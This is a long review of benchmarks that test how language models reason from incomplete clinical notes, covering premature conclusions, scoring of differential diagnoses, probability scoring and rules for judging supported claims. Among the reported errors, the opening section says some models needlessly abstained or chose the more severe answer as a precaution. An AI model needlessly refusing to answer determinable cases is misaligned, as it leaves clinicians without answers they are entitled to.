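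A doctor classified the errors that the models made when reasoning step by step. In 75.9% of them (81.6% in the preprint), the model had assumed a plausible value for missing information and drawn a definite conclusion from it. Watanabe and colleagues call this imputation. In another 16.7%, the model treated incompleteness as decisive in itself, and either abstained or chose the more severe answer as a precaution.

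The high share of imputation errors is of limited informative value because most errors occurred on undeterminable cases. The accuracy tables imply 275 errors with this prompt, 216 of them on such cases. Giving a definite answer to an undeterminable case almost always requires assuming something about the missing items, so imputation was bound to be the most common error. The error analysis also covers only 245 errors rather than 275, and the paper does not explain the difference.

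One published example concerns a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, whose illness counts as severe if he scores at least 3 on the Glasgow-Imrie scale. His four known items scored 0, and the case didn't mention the other four, so his score could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing blood results and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for the illness to count as severe. It then answered "Not met", because none of the known items had scored a point.

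The opposite error occurred with a newborn whose known items on the Apgar score added up to 7, where 7 or more is normal. The score for muscle tone was missing, but it could only add points. GPT-5.2 answered "Unable to determine" because one item was missing, without checking whether it could change the result.

### Whether reasoning is at fault

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is their reasoning, rather than their readiness to abstain. In the researchers' view, the models don't consider every possibility for the missing facts, including unlikely ones, or check whether the conclusion still holds in each case.

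Several results do count against a simple reluctance to abstain. If reluctance were the problem, a dramatic plea should have helped, but it added only about 2 points to accuracy on undeterminable cases. By comparison, a milder safety instruction cut the rate of wrong choices on altered exam questions from about 70% to 48% in experiments by Handler and colleagues. The models also approved most of their premature answers in the self-checks, where a model that detected the problem could have marked its answer "Incorrect" without abstaining.

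The models also did worse on undeterminable cases when the scoring system had more than five items (32% correct, compared with 59% for shorter systems). This is consistent with a difficulty in reasoning, since longer systems have more possibilities to consider. But only four systems had more than five items, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

The pancreatitis example is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that would change the answer, but dismissed it as unlikely. The scoring was based on what was certain. The Apgar example is a much clearer failure to reason through the possibilities.

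Another explanation is that the models treat unmentioned findings as absent. Doctors often leave normal findings out of their notes, and some benchmarks build in the same assumption. The instructions for writing synthetic notes in *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a widely used test of medical calculations, allow yes-or-no items to go unmentioned. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, points out that the benchmark then treats them as absent or normal. A model that fills in "no previous stroke" would therefore be right on MedCalc-Bench and wrong on ClinDet-Bench. None of the three main prompts in ClinDet-Bench specified how to interpret unmentioned items.

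A missing test result can itself be evidence. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) note in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* that intensive care doctors usually reserve an invasive blood-gas test for patients in acute respiratory distress, so the lack of a result suggests that nobody was very worried. But they found that models did not use such patterns unless instructed to. The models in ClinDet-Bench were therefore probably following a habit rather than reasoning carefully about which tests were missing.

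Giving the models the procedure and worked examples raised their accuracy to between 88 and 98% on both kinds of incomplete case. Watanabe and colleagues take this to mean that models can carry out the reasoning but do not plan it unaided. However, the examples also stated that an unmentioned item could be worth 0 or 1 point, and one of them ended in "Unable to determine". The improvement could have come from the procedure, from learning how to treat unmentioned items, or from seeing that abstention was acceptable.

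An experiment could help separate these explanations by adding only one sentence to the plain prompt: "Findings that the description does not mention are unknown, not absent." If accuracy on undeterminable cases rose to around 90%, a lack of reasoning ability could not have been the main obstacle.

A study by Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, provides some indirect evidence that it would rise. The study used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to record each finding as present, absent or unknown, it recorded an unmentioned finding as "absent" in only about one in 45 cases. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same family, drew premature conclusions on 40% of the undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench. The tasks differ, since Haiku only had to record findings and ordinary code did the scoring. Still, a small model could tell "unknown"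 from "absent" when the form had a place for both.

Vera Zúñiga also tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could question a simulated clinician, run the calculator or declare a case undeterminable. Half of the cases were undeterminable from the note alone, but the agent answered too early in only 0.2% of all cases. This rate rose to 2.7% when the clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none. The agent had a list of the required inputs and could ask for them, so these rates aren't comparable with those of ClinDet-Bench. Still, they make it hard to accept Watanabe and colleagues' suggestion that this kind of judgement is "fundamentally difficult" for language models.

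The models most likely reached most of their premature conclusions by treating an unmentioned finding as probably absent and accepting that as enough to decide. Doing so is still dangerous. When Vera Zúñiga made his system treat missing findings as normal, it placed 8.5% of patients in a lower risk category than their true one, compared with 0.1% when it asked about the missing findings that mattered. In a sample of 584 real published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in only 52%, and in only 13% of those scored with HEART, a system for chest pain. Filling in normal values gave the right category for 69% of the reports.

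### The correlation, the labels and the missing human baseline

In the preprint, Watanabe and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.45 between accuracy on determinable and undeterminable cases (p = 0.027), which they took as evidence of a trade-off between premature conclusions and needless abstention. After they doubled the number of cases, the correlation weakened to −0.35 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.097).

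Even that p-value is too low, because the calculation treats the 24 data points as independent when they come from only eight models, each tested with three prompts. With the plain prompt alone, the correlation across the eight models is only about −0.2, which could easily be due to chance.

A strong trade-off would also have made the paper's main conclusion harder to support. If models differed only in how readily they abstain, the more cautious ones would do better on undeterminable cases and worse on determinable ones, so the two scores would have a strong negative correlation. But some models are better at the task. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 on both kinds of case with all three main prompts. Smaller differences between models are less reliable, because no model was tested on more than 64 cases of each kind.

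One physician created and checked all the cases and answers. The rule makes the labels easier to check than most medical judgements, but someone still has to convert the text into points correctly. A published example gives the possible CHADS2 scores of a 65-year-old man with a previous stroke as 3 to 5. The case doesn't mention hypertension, heart failure or diabetes, so the range should be 2 to 5. The answer is "Met" either way, but a similar error near the threshold would produce a wrong label.

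Such slips can affect many cases at once. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in that benchmark's calculators. In one, a misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. Having a second person score the ClinDet-Bench cases independently would be an easy safeguard.

The benchmark also has no measured human baseline. Watanabe and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because human performance on a deterministic task is theoretically 100%. That holds only if people read an unmentioned finding as unknown. Doctors who saw the pancreatitis case with the same prompt might well answer "Not met", as Gemini did. If many did, the benchmark would partly be measuring whether a model interprets the instructions as Watanabe and colleagues do. Testing even a few dozen doctors would show how serious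 this problem is.

### Finding a threshold when there is no scoring system

A points table gives the relevant facts, their possible values, a way to combine them and a threshold. The anaemia note has none of these. If the question is which disease the woman has, the list of possibilities is open-ended, and some rare condition could nearly always explain the findings. The strict rule would then require abstention on almost every note, and a model that always abstains would again score best.

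Formal diagnostic criteria could sometimes show whether incomplete information is still enough. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions such as eligibility checks, in which a rule combines conditions that are each satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. A piece of evidence is critical if changing it could change the decision. By analogy, a woman has iron deficiency anaemia if her haemoglobin is low and she lacks iron. Her ferritin therefore matters if her haemoglobin is 10.2 g/dL, but not if it is 13.5, because then she isn't anaemic. Identifying critical evidence is hard for a model even when the rule is supplied. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained for this was right 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and it beat all six alternatives they tried.

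For questions about treatment, the threshold can be a probability of disease. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) uses two such thresholds in a model of pneumonia. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats immediately above the upper one, and gathers more information in between. A test designer could calculate the probability of disease for each possible value of a missing fact and check whether the decision ever changes.

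Suppose a doctor would give the woman iron tablets if the probability of iron deficiency were above 0.2. Based on the note alone, the probability is 0.7. Learning the size of her red cells might change it to 0.8 or 0.5, but the doctor would give iron in either case, so this decision doesn't require the cell size. A high ferritin result might reduce the probability to 0.05, so the ferritin test could change the decision. These numbers are invented, and a real test would need numbers from doctors or data.

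The threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If *C* is the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease and *M* is the harm of failing to treat someone who does, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above *C*/(*C* + *M*). The threshold of 0.2 would follow if leaving iron deficiency untreated were four times as bad as giving iron needlessly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes questions that leave out *C* or *M*. No threshold exists in that case, and the correct response is to give a probability, point out the missing value and make no decision. Clinical notes almost never state these values, so a test designer would have to add them to the question or take a threshold from a guideline.

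A graded measure could be used instead of requiring certainty. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes the same-decision probability, which is the chance that a decision would stay the same if the missing facts became known. This probability is 1 when a case is determinable. For the CHADS2 patient with hypertension and an unknown history of stroke, the same-decision probability of "Not met" is 0.9 if 10% of such patients have had a stroke.

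A designer could then require abstention only when the same-decision probability falls below, say, 0.95. Under that rule, Gemini's answer about the pancreatitis patient might count as correct. The cut-off would have to be higher where a wrong decision could be fatal. Estimating the probabilities requires data on how often the missing findings occur in similar patients. Researchers can also define sufficiency by how often a given model answers correctly from the evidence, but the result depends on the model as well as the note.

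## Eliciting and scoring hypotheses

A model that can't determine the diagnosis can still list the possibilities and estimate how likely each one is. How much of that list and those estimates a test designer sees depends on how the question is asked. The table shows four ways to ask about the anaemic woman in the original note, with an invented answer to each.

| Request | Example answer | What it reveals about uncertainty |
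|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | Iron deficiency | Nothing |
| A ranked list | Iron deficiency, thalassaemia trait, vitamin B12 deficiency | Which alternatives the model considers, and in what order |
| A list with probabilities | Iron deficiency 0.6, thalassaemia trait 0.2, anything else 0.2 | How likely the model thinks each alternative is |
| The effect of a new fact | A ferritin of 8 µg/L makes iron deficiency much more likely | Whether the model adjusts its view by a suitable amount |

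A model might answer "iron deficiency" whether it gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, so a single diagnosis doesn't show how confident the model is or which alternatives it would list. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* reports a test of ChatGPT-3.5 on 40 hospital case records. When asked for a differential diagnosis, the chatbot included the right answer in 17 cases. When then asked to narrow its list to the most likely diagnosis, it was right in 11. In the other six, it had listed the right diagnosis but chosen another. A test that asked only for one diagnosis would have scored those six the same as the 23 cases where the right diagnosis was never listed.

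### Scoring a list

The usual way to score a ranked list is top-*k* inclusion, which gives a point if the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries. This method ignores confidence. Suppose two models rank iron deficiency first, one with a probability of 0.98 and the other with 0.4. If iron deficiency is correct, both get the same score, although only the second expressed much doubt.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used a graded version of this rule. They gave 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. Two doctors rated each of its lists of possible diagnoses on the Bond score, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). The model listed the exact diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first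 in 52%. Also counting lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis raised the figure to 97.9%. The success rate for the same answers is therefore 52%, 78% or 98%, depending on what counts as success.

In one case from the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the patient had a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model listed anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the correct infection third, which earned the full score of 5. The list may well have been sensible, but the score would have been the same if the model had put the correct infection first or tenth.

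In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the doctor who blogs as allenlimd objects that the prompt didn't limit the length of the list, so the score favours models that list everything. The objection applies even more strongly to the study's five patient-management cases, on which o1-preview scored a median of 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional resources. According to allenlimd, the scoring scheme mostly adds points for each correct item and deducts nothing for needless ones. One question offered 19 points across 22 items. A doctor who names only the few steps that matter can't score highly on such a question, so the 55-point gap is poor evidence of better judgement.

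Limiting the number of entries reduces the advantage of long lists. A designer can also report how often the first entry was right, as Brodeur and colleagues did.

When notes are incomplete, a good list can lack the diagnosis that turns out to be true, and neither remedy solves this problem. If the woman with anaemia proved to have a rare bone marrow disorder, that would not show that a doctor who had listed iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait had reasoned badly. The list should be judged on the evidence available at the time. One measure in the same study comes closer to this. For 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor should consider early, included in the list written from the first description of the patient. The median share for o1-preview was 0.92, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or for doctors.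 A model can do well on this measure even if the patient turns out to have none of the dangerous conditions.

### Scoring probabilities

If the model assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, a designer can score them with the multi-class Brier score, which extends the score for confidence in a single answer. The multi-class score is the sum of (*p* − *o*)² over all the hypotheses, where *p* is the probability the model gave a hypothesis and *o* is 1 if that hypothesis is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for complete confidence in the true hypothesis and 2 for complete confidence in a false one.

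The answer in the table assigned probabilities of 0.6 to iron deficiency, 0.2 to thalassaemia trait and 0.2 to anything else. If the woman has iron deficiency, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. If she has thalassaemia trait instead, the score is 0.6² + (0.2 − 1)² + 0.2² = 1.04.

Unlike top-*k* inclusion, this score penalises both overconfidence and needless vagueness. Suppose that among many women with the same note, 60% have iron deficiency, 20% have thalassaemia trait and 20% have something else. The table compares three ways of answering.

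| Probabilities given | Score if iron deficiency is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model that assigns all its probability to one hypothesis scores best for most of the women but has the worst average score. No other probabilities would score better on average than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so exaggerating confidence would not improve a model's average score.

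The formula requires hypotheses that exclude one another, so coeliac disease and iron deficiency can't each have a share of the probability, because a patient can have both. The designer can define categories that don't overlap, or ask for a separate probability for each condition and score it against whether the patient has that condition. The list also needs an "anything else" category, since otherwise the model has to divide all the probability among conditions that may all be wrong. The designer should fix the categories in advance, because scores aren't comparable if models choose their own.

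The score also requires the correct answer, which the note doesn't contain. One alternative is to compare the model's probability with a reference probability. Brodeur and colleagues did this with five primary care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had answered in an earlier study. Each case asked for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one, and an expert panel had set the reference values from published estimates. Across 100 runs per case, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, or slightly better, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. Allenlimd points out that the models, though more consistent, overestimated the likelihood of uncommon conditions, as the clinicians did.

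A reference value for an updated probability can come from simple arithmetic. Suppose the probability that the woman lacks iron is 0.7, and a ferritin test detects 85% of people with iron deficiency and wrongly flags 8% of those without it, as in the figures reported earlier for a cut-off of 45 µg/L. After a positive result, the probability is

(0.7 × 0.85) / (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.08) = 0.96.

After a negative result, the probability of iron deficiency is 0.28. A model that moves only from 0.7 to 0.75 after a positive result has given the test too little weight. An evaluator can detect this error without knowing whether the woman lacked iron. However, the calculation depends on accurate inputs, and a test's performance in one group of patients may not carry over to another.

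### Rating the effect of a new fact

Most new facts have no published detection rates, so medical schools rely on expert judgment. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis, then learns a new fact and rates its effect on the hypothesis from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no effect. The examinee earns credit for agreeing with a panel of experts who rated the same item.

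For the anaemia note, the hypothesis might be iron deficiency and the new fact might be that the woman's red cells are small. Experts could reasonably differ, because thalassaemia trait also produces small cells. Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. Each answer's score is its number of votes divided by the number for the most popular answer. An answer of +1 therefore scores 6/6 = 1, 0 scores 3/6 = 0.5, +2 scores 1/6 = 0.17, and negative ratings score 0 because no expert chose them.

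The partial credit allows for disagreement among the experts, which an exam with one right answer can't do. But it can also give an answer in the direction most experts chose less credit than a neutral answer. Most of the experts think that small cells make iron deficiency more likely, yet a model that answers +2, which is in that direction, gets a third of the credit of a model that answers that cell size makes no difference.

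McCoy and colleagues turned this format into a benchmark for language models. They assembled 750 questions from 10 datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o had the highest score of four models, at 63.6%. The version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covered ten models. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores for five of them:

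| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 |

Models matched or beat the students on several of the tests, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these scores are out of date.

McCoy and colleagues found that the models overused the extreme ratings and often failed to recognise when a new fact should make no difference. They interpret this as overconfidence. PcMed Project adds that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores give mixed support for that idea, since the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o, but o3, also a reasoning model, did best.

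### Whether cautious ratings raise the score

Years before anyone gave these tests to language models, critics argued that scores depend partly on how readily people choose extreme ratings. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed an earlier test's results in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (2013) and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who used the scale as intended. Extreme ratings earn less credit on average because of how designers select questions, combined with a statistical artefact of the format. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend this kind of scoring. In a follow-up letter, *Script concordance tests* (2014), they maintained that strong inferences about examinees require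 stronger evidence.

There is also evidence in favour of the format. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9, and fourth-year students outscored third-year students by about 5 points. The test therefore probably measures something that increases with training. Always answering 0 is also less effective on some tests than on the one that Lineberry and colleagues examined. On three tests with panels of at least 15 experts, it would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee, which is still better than random guessing.

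These findings reduce the worry that an examinee could pass without any medical knowledge, but they don't show that two examinees with the same knowledge would get the same score if one preferred stronger ratings. This matters for models that favour extremes. A model that chooses +2 where the experts choose +1 may be overconfident, or it may apply "much more likely" to smaller changes in probability than the experts do, since the scale doesn't define how large a change deserves a 2.

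Rescoring the existing answers on a three-point scale would help distinguish these explanations. In the example with small red cells, seven of the ten experts chose a positive rating and three chose 0. If +1 and +2 both count as "more likely", the model's answer of +2 scores 1 instead of 0.17, and an answer of 0 scores 3/7 = 0.43. If the models then matched the attending physicians, their deficit would mostly reflect how they use the scale. If they still scored lower, the more likely cause would be the other error that McCoy and colleagues describe, treating irrelevant facts as relevant, which a three-point scale would still penalize.

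Designers who want to measure the size of an update should ask for a probability before and after the new fact, since a change from 0.7 to 0.96 is open to much less interpretation than a +2. If only ratings are practical, they should include enough questions on which the experts choose −2 or +2 that a model can't raise its score by always avoiding those ratings.

### Why two studies of differentials seem to disagree

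In April 2026, two prominent studies appeared to reach opposite conclusions about whether models can produce a good differential diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues reported a success rate of 78.3%. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and reported failure rates for differential diagnosis "often exceeding 0.80". Its press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, made the stronger claim that all of the models failed more than 80% of the time. It also reported that they all got the final diagnosis right in more than 90% of cases.

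The two studies asked for different things:

| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | The early part of a case | A detailed case record |
| Task | Choose every option that applies | Write a list of diagnoses |
| Success | All correct options and no incorrect ones | The exact diagnosis anywhere on the list |
| Result | Success often below 20% | Success in 78.3% of cases |

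All-or-nothing scoring is very strict when a question has many options. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in about 20% of cases (0.85¹⁰). Real errors probably cluster, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can have an 80% failure rate and still produce fairly good lists.

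Other results in the same paper suggest that the lists were fairly good. Every model's average accuracy over all the questions was between 0.81 and 0.90. In a regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis was 0.08 lower than on the reference question type, apparently the choice of tests, and 0.21 lower than on final diagnosis. These figures are compatible with 20% accuracy on differentials only if they include credit for partly correct answers. The models were clearly weaker at the start of a case than at the end, but the gap was about 20 points by this measure and more than 70 by the one in the press release.

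Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but a failure rate can't show premature closure because it also counts other errors. A model fails the question if it leaves out thalassaemia trait, but also if it includes everything the experts chose and adds one unlikely condition, which is closer to the opposite fault. Counting omitted and added options separately would show which error the models made.

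The paper's summary measure, called PrIME-LLM, has problems of its own. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) on five axes and join the points into a pentagon. The score is the area of this pentagon divided by the area for a perfect model, which works out as

(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5,

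where *a* to *e* are the five accuracies in the order of the axes. They present this as a way to reward balanced performance and to reveal differences that average accuracy hides, since the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

Most of that wider spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 in every area scores 0.64, and one with 0.88 scores 0.77. The measure also ranked the models almost exactly as average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.98. It doesn't reliably give balanced models higher scores. A model with perfect accuracy in three areas and 0.5 in two neighbouring ones also averages 0.8, but it scores 0.65, slightly above the balanced model's 0.64. If the two weak areas aren't neighbours, the score falls to 0.60, so the result depends on the arbitrary order of the axes. Reporting the five accuracies separately would be simpler and more informative.

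The amount of information shown also explains part of the contrast between the studies. The best evidence comes from another experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, which added information in stages but kept the scoring fixed. They gave the o1 model and two attending physicians the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department, as they stood at three stages. Each wrote a differential, which was shortened to at most five diagnoses for grading. Two other doctors, who did not know who had written which list, checked whether each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The table shows the percentage of lists that did.

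| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The additional information raised o1's score by 14.5 points. An older experiment, *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, found a similar effect in 30 short cases. ChatGPT's diagnosis was right in 76.6% of cases when it saw only the patient's history, and in 93.3% when it saw everything. The gap between the headline results of the two 2026 studies is almost 60 points. If information has a similar effect in the MSD cases, it accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the strict scoring probably accounts for most of the rest. These are rough estimates because the studies also used different cases and models. Rao and colleagues could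 check them by counting how often the eventual diagnosis was among the options a model selected at the start.

Neither headline result settles how well models handle incomplete information. Rao and colleagues did not test doctors on their questions, so we don't know whether doctors would also fail 80% of them. They also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and a single medical student graded each response. Both studies used published cases, some of which the models may have seen in training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

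The emergency experiment is stronger because the patients were real and the doctors worked from the same records as the model. Allenlimd notes that the model's lead shrank as the information grew, and suggests that scoring by inclusion favours a model most when there is little information to narrow down the list. The limit of five diagnoses makes this explanation less convincing here but doesn't rule it out, since a physician could still have listed fewer. The triage records also included a presumptive diagnosis, so even the earliest stage gave more guidance than the anaemia note does. The two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which makes small differences unreliable.

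These results show how often o1 was right at each stage, but not whether its confidence was appropriate. A future version could ask for the probability that the right diagnosis is on the list. For a calibrated model with o1's accuracy, that probability would average about 0.67 at triage and 0.82 at admission. An average of 0.82 at triage would mean the model was not accounting for how much information was still missing.

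## Separating supported from speculative inferences

A probability for each diagnosis doesn't show a reader which sentences of an answer to rely on. Models usually reply in prose, which can mix facts from the note, conclusions drawn from it and guesses. Suppose a model writes this about the anaemic woman:

> She is anaemic. She has iron deficiency caused by her heavy periods, though coeliac disease is also possible.

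A test designer can separate the supported inferences from the speculative ones in four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims. This one makes four: she is anaemic, she lacks iron, her heavy periods caused the iron deficiency, and she could have coeliac disease.
2. Look in the note for the evidence for each claim, and copy out the exact words. For "she is anaemic", they are "Haemoglobin 10.2 g/dL".
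3. Label each claim as supported or unsupported, using a rule chosen in advance.
4. Compare the label with the strength of the wording. "Has iron deficiency" is too strong for this note, which justifies only "probably lacks iron". "Could be anaemic" would be too weak.

An error in splitting a text into claims can make its score wrong. If the splitter drops "possible", the claim becomes "she has coeliac disease", and the scorer penalises the model for something it never asserted. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) instruct the language model that splits their texts to preserve negations and qualifiers. They also require an exact quotation for every claim labelled as supported, so a person can check the label.

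### Three rules for the same claims

Dua and colleagues evaluate discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They count a claim as supported only if the patient's earlier notes state every meaningful detail of it, in the same words or in an unambiguous paraphrase. They don't accept plausibility or outside medical knowledge as support.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue for a more lenient rule that also counts a claim as supported if it is a medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software, and they evaluate SOAP notes, a standard four-part record of a consultation.

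In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) accept an inference if it is clinically defensible and suitably qualified. A plausible finding that nobody documented remains unsupported. They have not yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree with one another.

The table applies the three rules to claims about the anaemic woman.

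| Claim | Strict | Lenient | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has been tired for two months | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She is anaemic | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| She probably lacks iron | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| She lacks iron | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| She could have coeliac disease | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| She has coeliac disease | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
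| Her red cells are small | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A strict rule counts an inference as supported only if the note states it. This rule excludes the patient's anaemia, the only diagnosis the note establishes, because recognising that a haemoglobin of 10.2 g/dL is low takes medical knowledge. A model could also get a perfect score under this rule by copying out the note.

The lenient rule gives "she lacks iron" and "she probably lacks iron" the same label, so a model isn't penalized for stating its best guess as fact. Vachhani and colleagues illustrate their definition of an acceptable inference with a hedged diagnosis, "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). But the generated note in their worked example states "Peptic ulcer disease" without a qualifier, and their lenient judge accepts it, even though the doctor in that consultation had named no diagnosis and was still ordering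 tests.

The rule Jiang and colleagues propose separates the two claims about iron, and so rewards a model for marking its guesses. It is the best of the three for short notes, where most useful conclusions are uncertain. It also takes the most work to score, because the scorer has to judge both the inference and its wording.

### How much the rule changes the score

Vachhani and colleagues had a language model judge SOAP notes generated from 100 consultations. With strict instructions, it flagged an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinations. With lenient instructions, it flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

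The change of rule doesn't account for the whole drop. The lenient judge also had access to a medical knowledge base and could draw evidence from all four sections of the consultation record. The strict judge's instructions were also more demanding than those of Dua and colleagues. Under them, the judge rejected "nausea without emesis", a plain paraphrase, because the patient had said "vomiting".

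Vachhani and colleagues interpret the similar averages as near parity with human judgement, but the judge and the annotators could have similar averages while flagging different claims. If the judge flagged 9 claims in 100 and the annotators flagged 10, the two sets might not overlap at all. Checking this requires a claim-by-claim comparison, which the paper doesn't report.

The worked example gives some reason for doubt. The lenient judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. Most errors in ClinDet-Bench also involved filling in a plausible value. The generated note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, and pack-years also depend on how many cigarettes he smoked a day. The paper's list of judged claims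 omits this one. It includes two fabrications that the judge caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, but neither appears in the generated note as printed.

The strict rule has the opposite problem, as Dua and colleagues show with 200 hospital admissions. Earlier notes supported 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' discharge summaries, compared with 65.4% in summaries by Llama 3.3 and 63.5% in those by Med42, a medical model. If the rule were used to measure quality, the doctors would rank far below both models.

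Dua and colleagues don't use it that way, because an unsupported fact may still be correct. It may be a sound conclusion from the notes, or it may come from a source the researchers did not include, such as laboratory records, medication orders or a conversation with the patient. They also had to cut the later notes from 86 admissions to fit the models' limits, but this doesn't explain the low figure, because support for the doctors' facts was even lower, at 14.3%, in the other 114 admissions. An invented clinical note avoids this ambiguity, since no other information about the patient exists.

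### Whether judges agree on support

Language models did most of the labelling in these studies. Five clinicians checked a total of 20 support labels for Dua and colleagues and agreed with 19. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same label in 88% of 797 cases. The sample was split about evenly between supported and unsupported facts, so kappa is about 0.76.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed check in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic clinical questions, along with relevant sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow every claim with an exact quotation from a guideline. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations fully supported the claim, partly supported it, did not support it or contradicted it. The study tests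 claims against guidelines rather than patient notes, but the judge's task would be much the same with notes.

The quotations fully supported between 33.8% (Kimi K3) and 79.0% (GPT-5 mini) of the claims they accompanied. If partial support is included, both models score above 99%. In a typical case of incomplete support, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be counselled about starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the quotation didn't mention when to start.

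Claude Opus 5 scored low on support in this study mostly because it quoted too little evidence, so low support doesn't mean that the models were guessing. When the judge searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found full evidence for another 316 of the model's 658 claims, which raised the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. A scorer should therefore search the whole note for evidence, whatever the model cites. This is easy when a note is only five phrases long.

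The study also shows why sentences should be split into separate claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim, so a sentence with a single unsupported detail could not receive full credit. For Claude Opus 5, 59.3% of claims under 25 words were fully supported, compared with 28.1% of those with 35 words or more.

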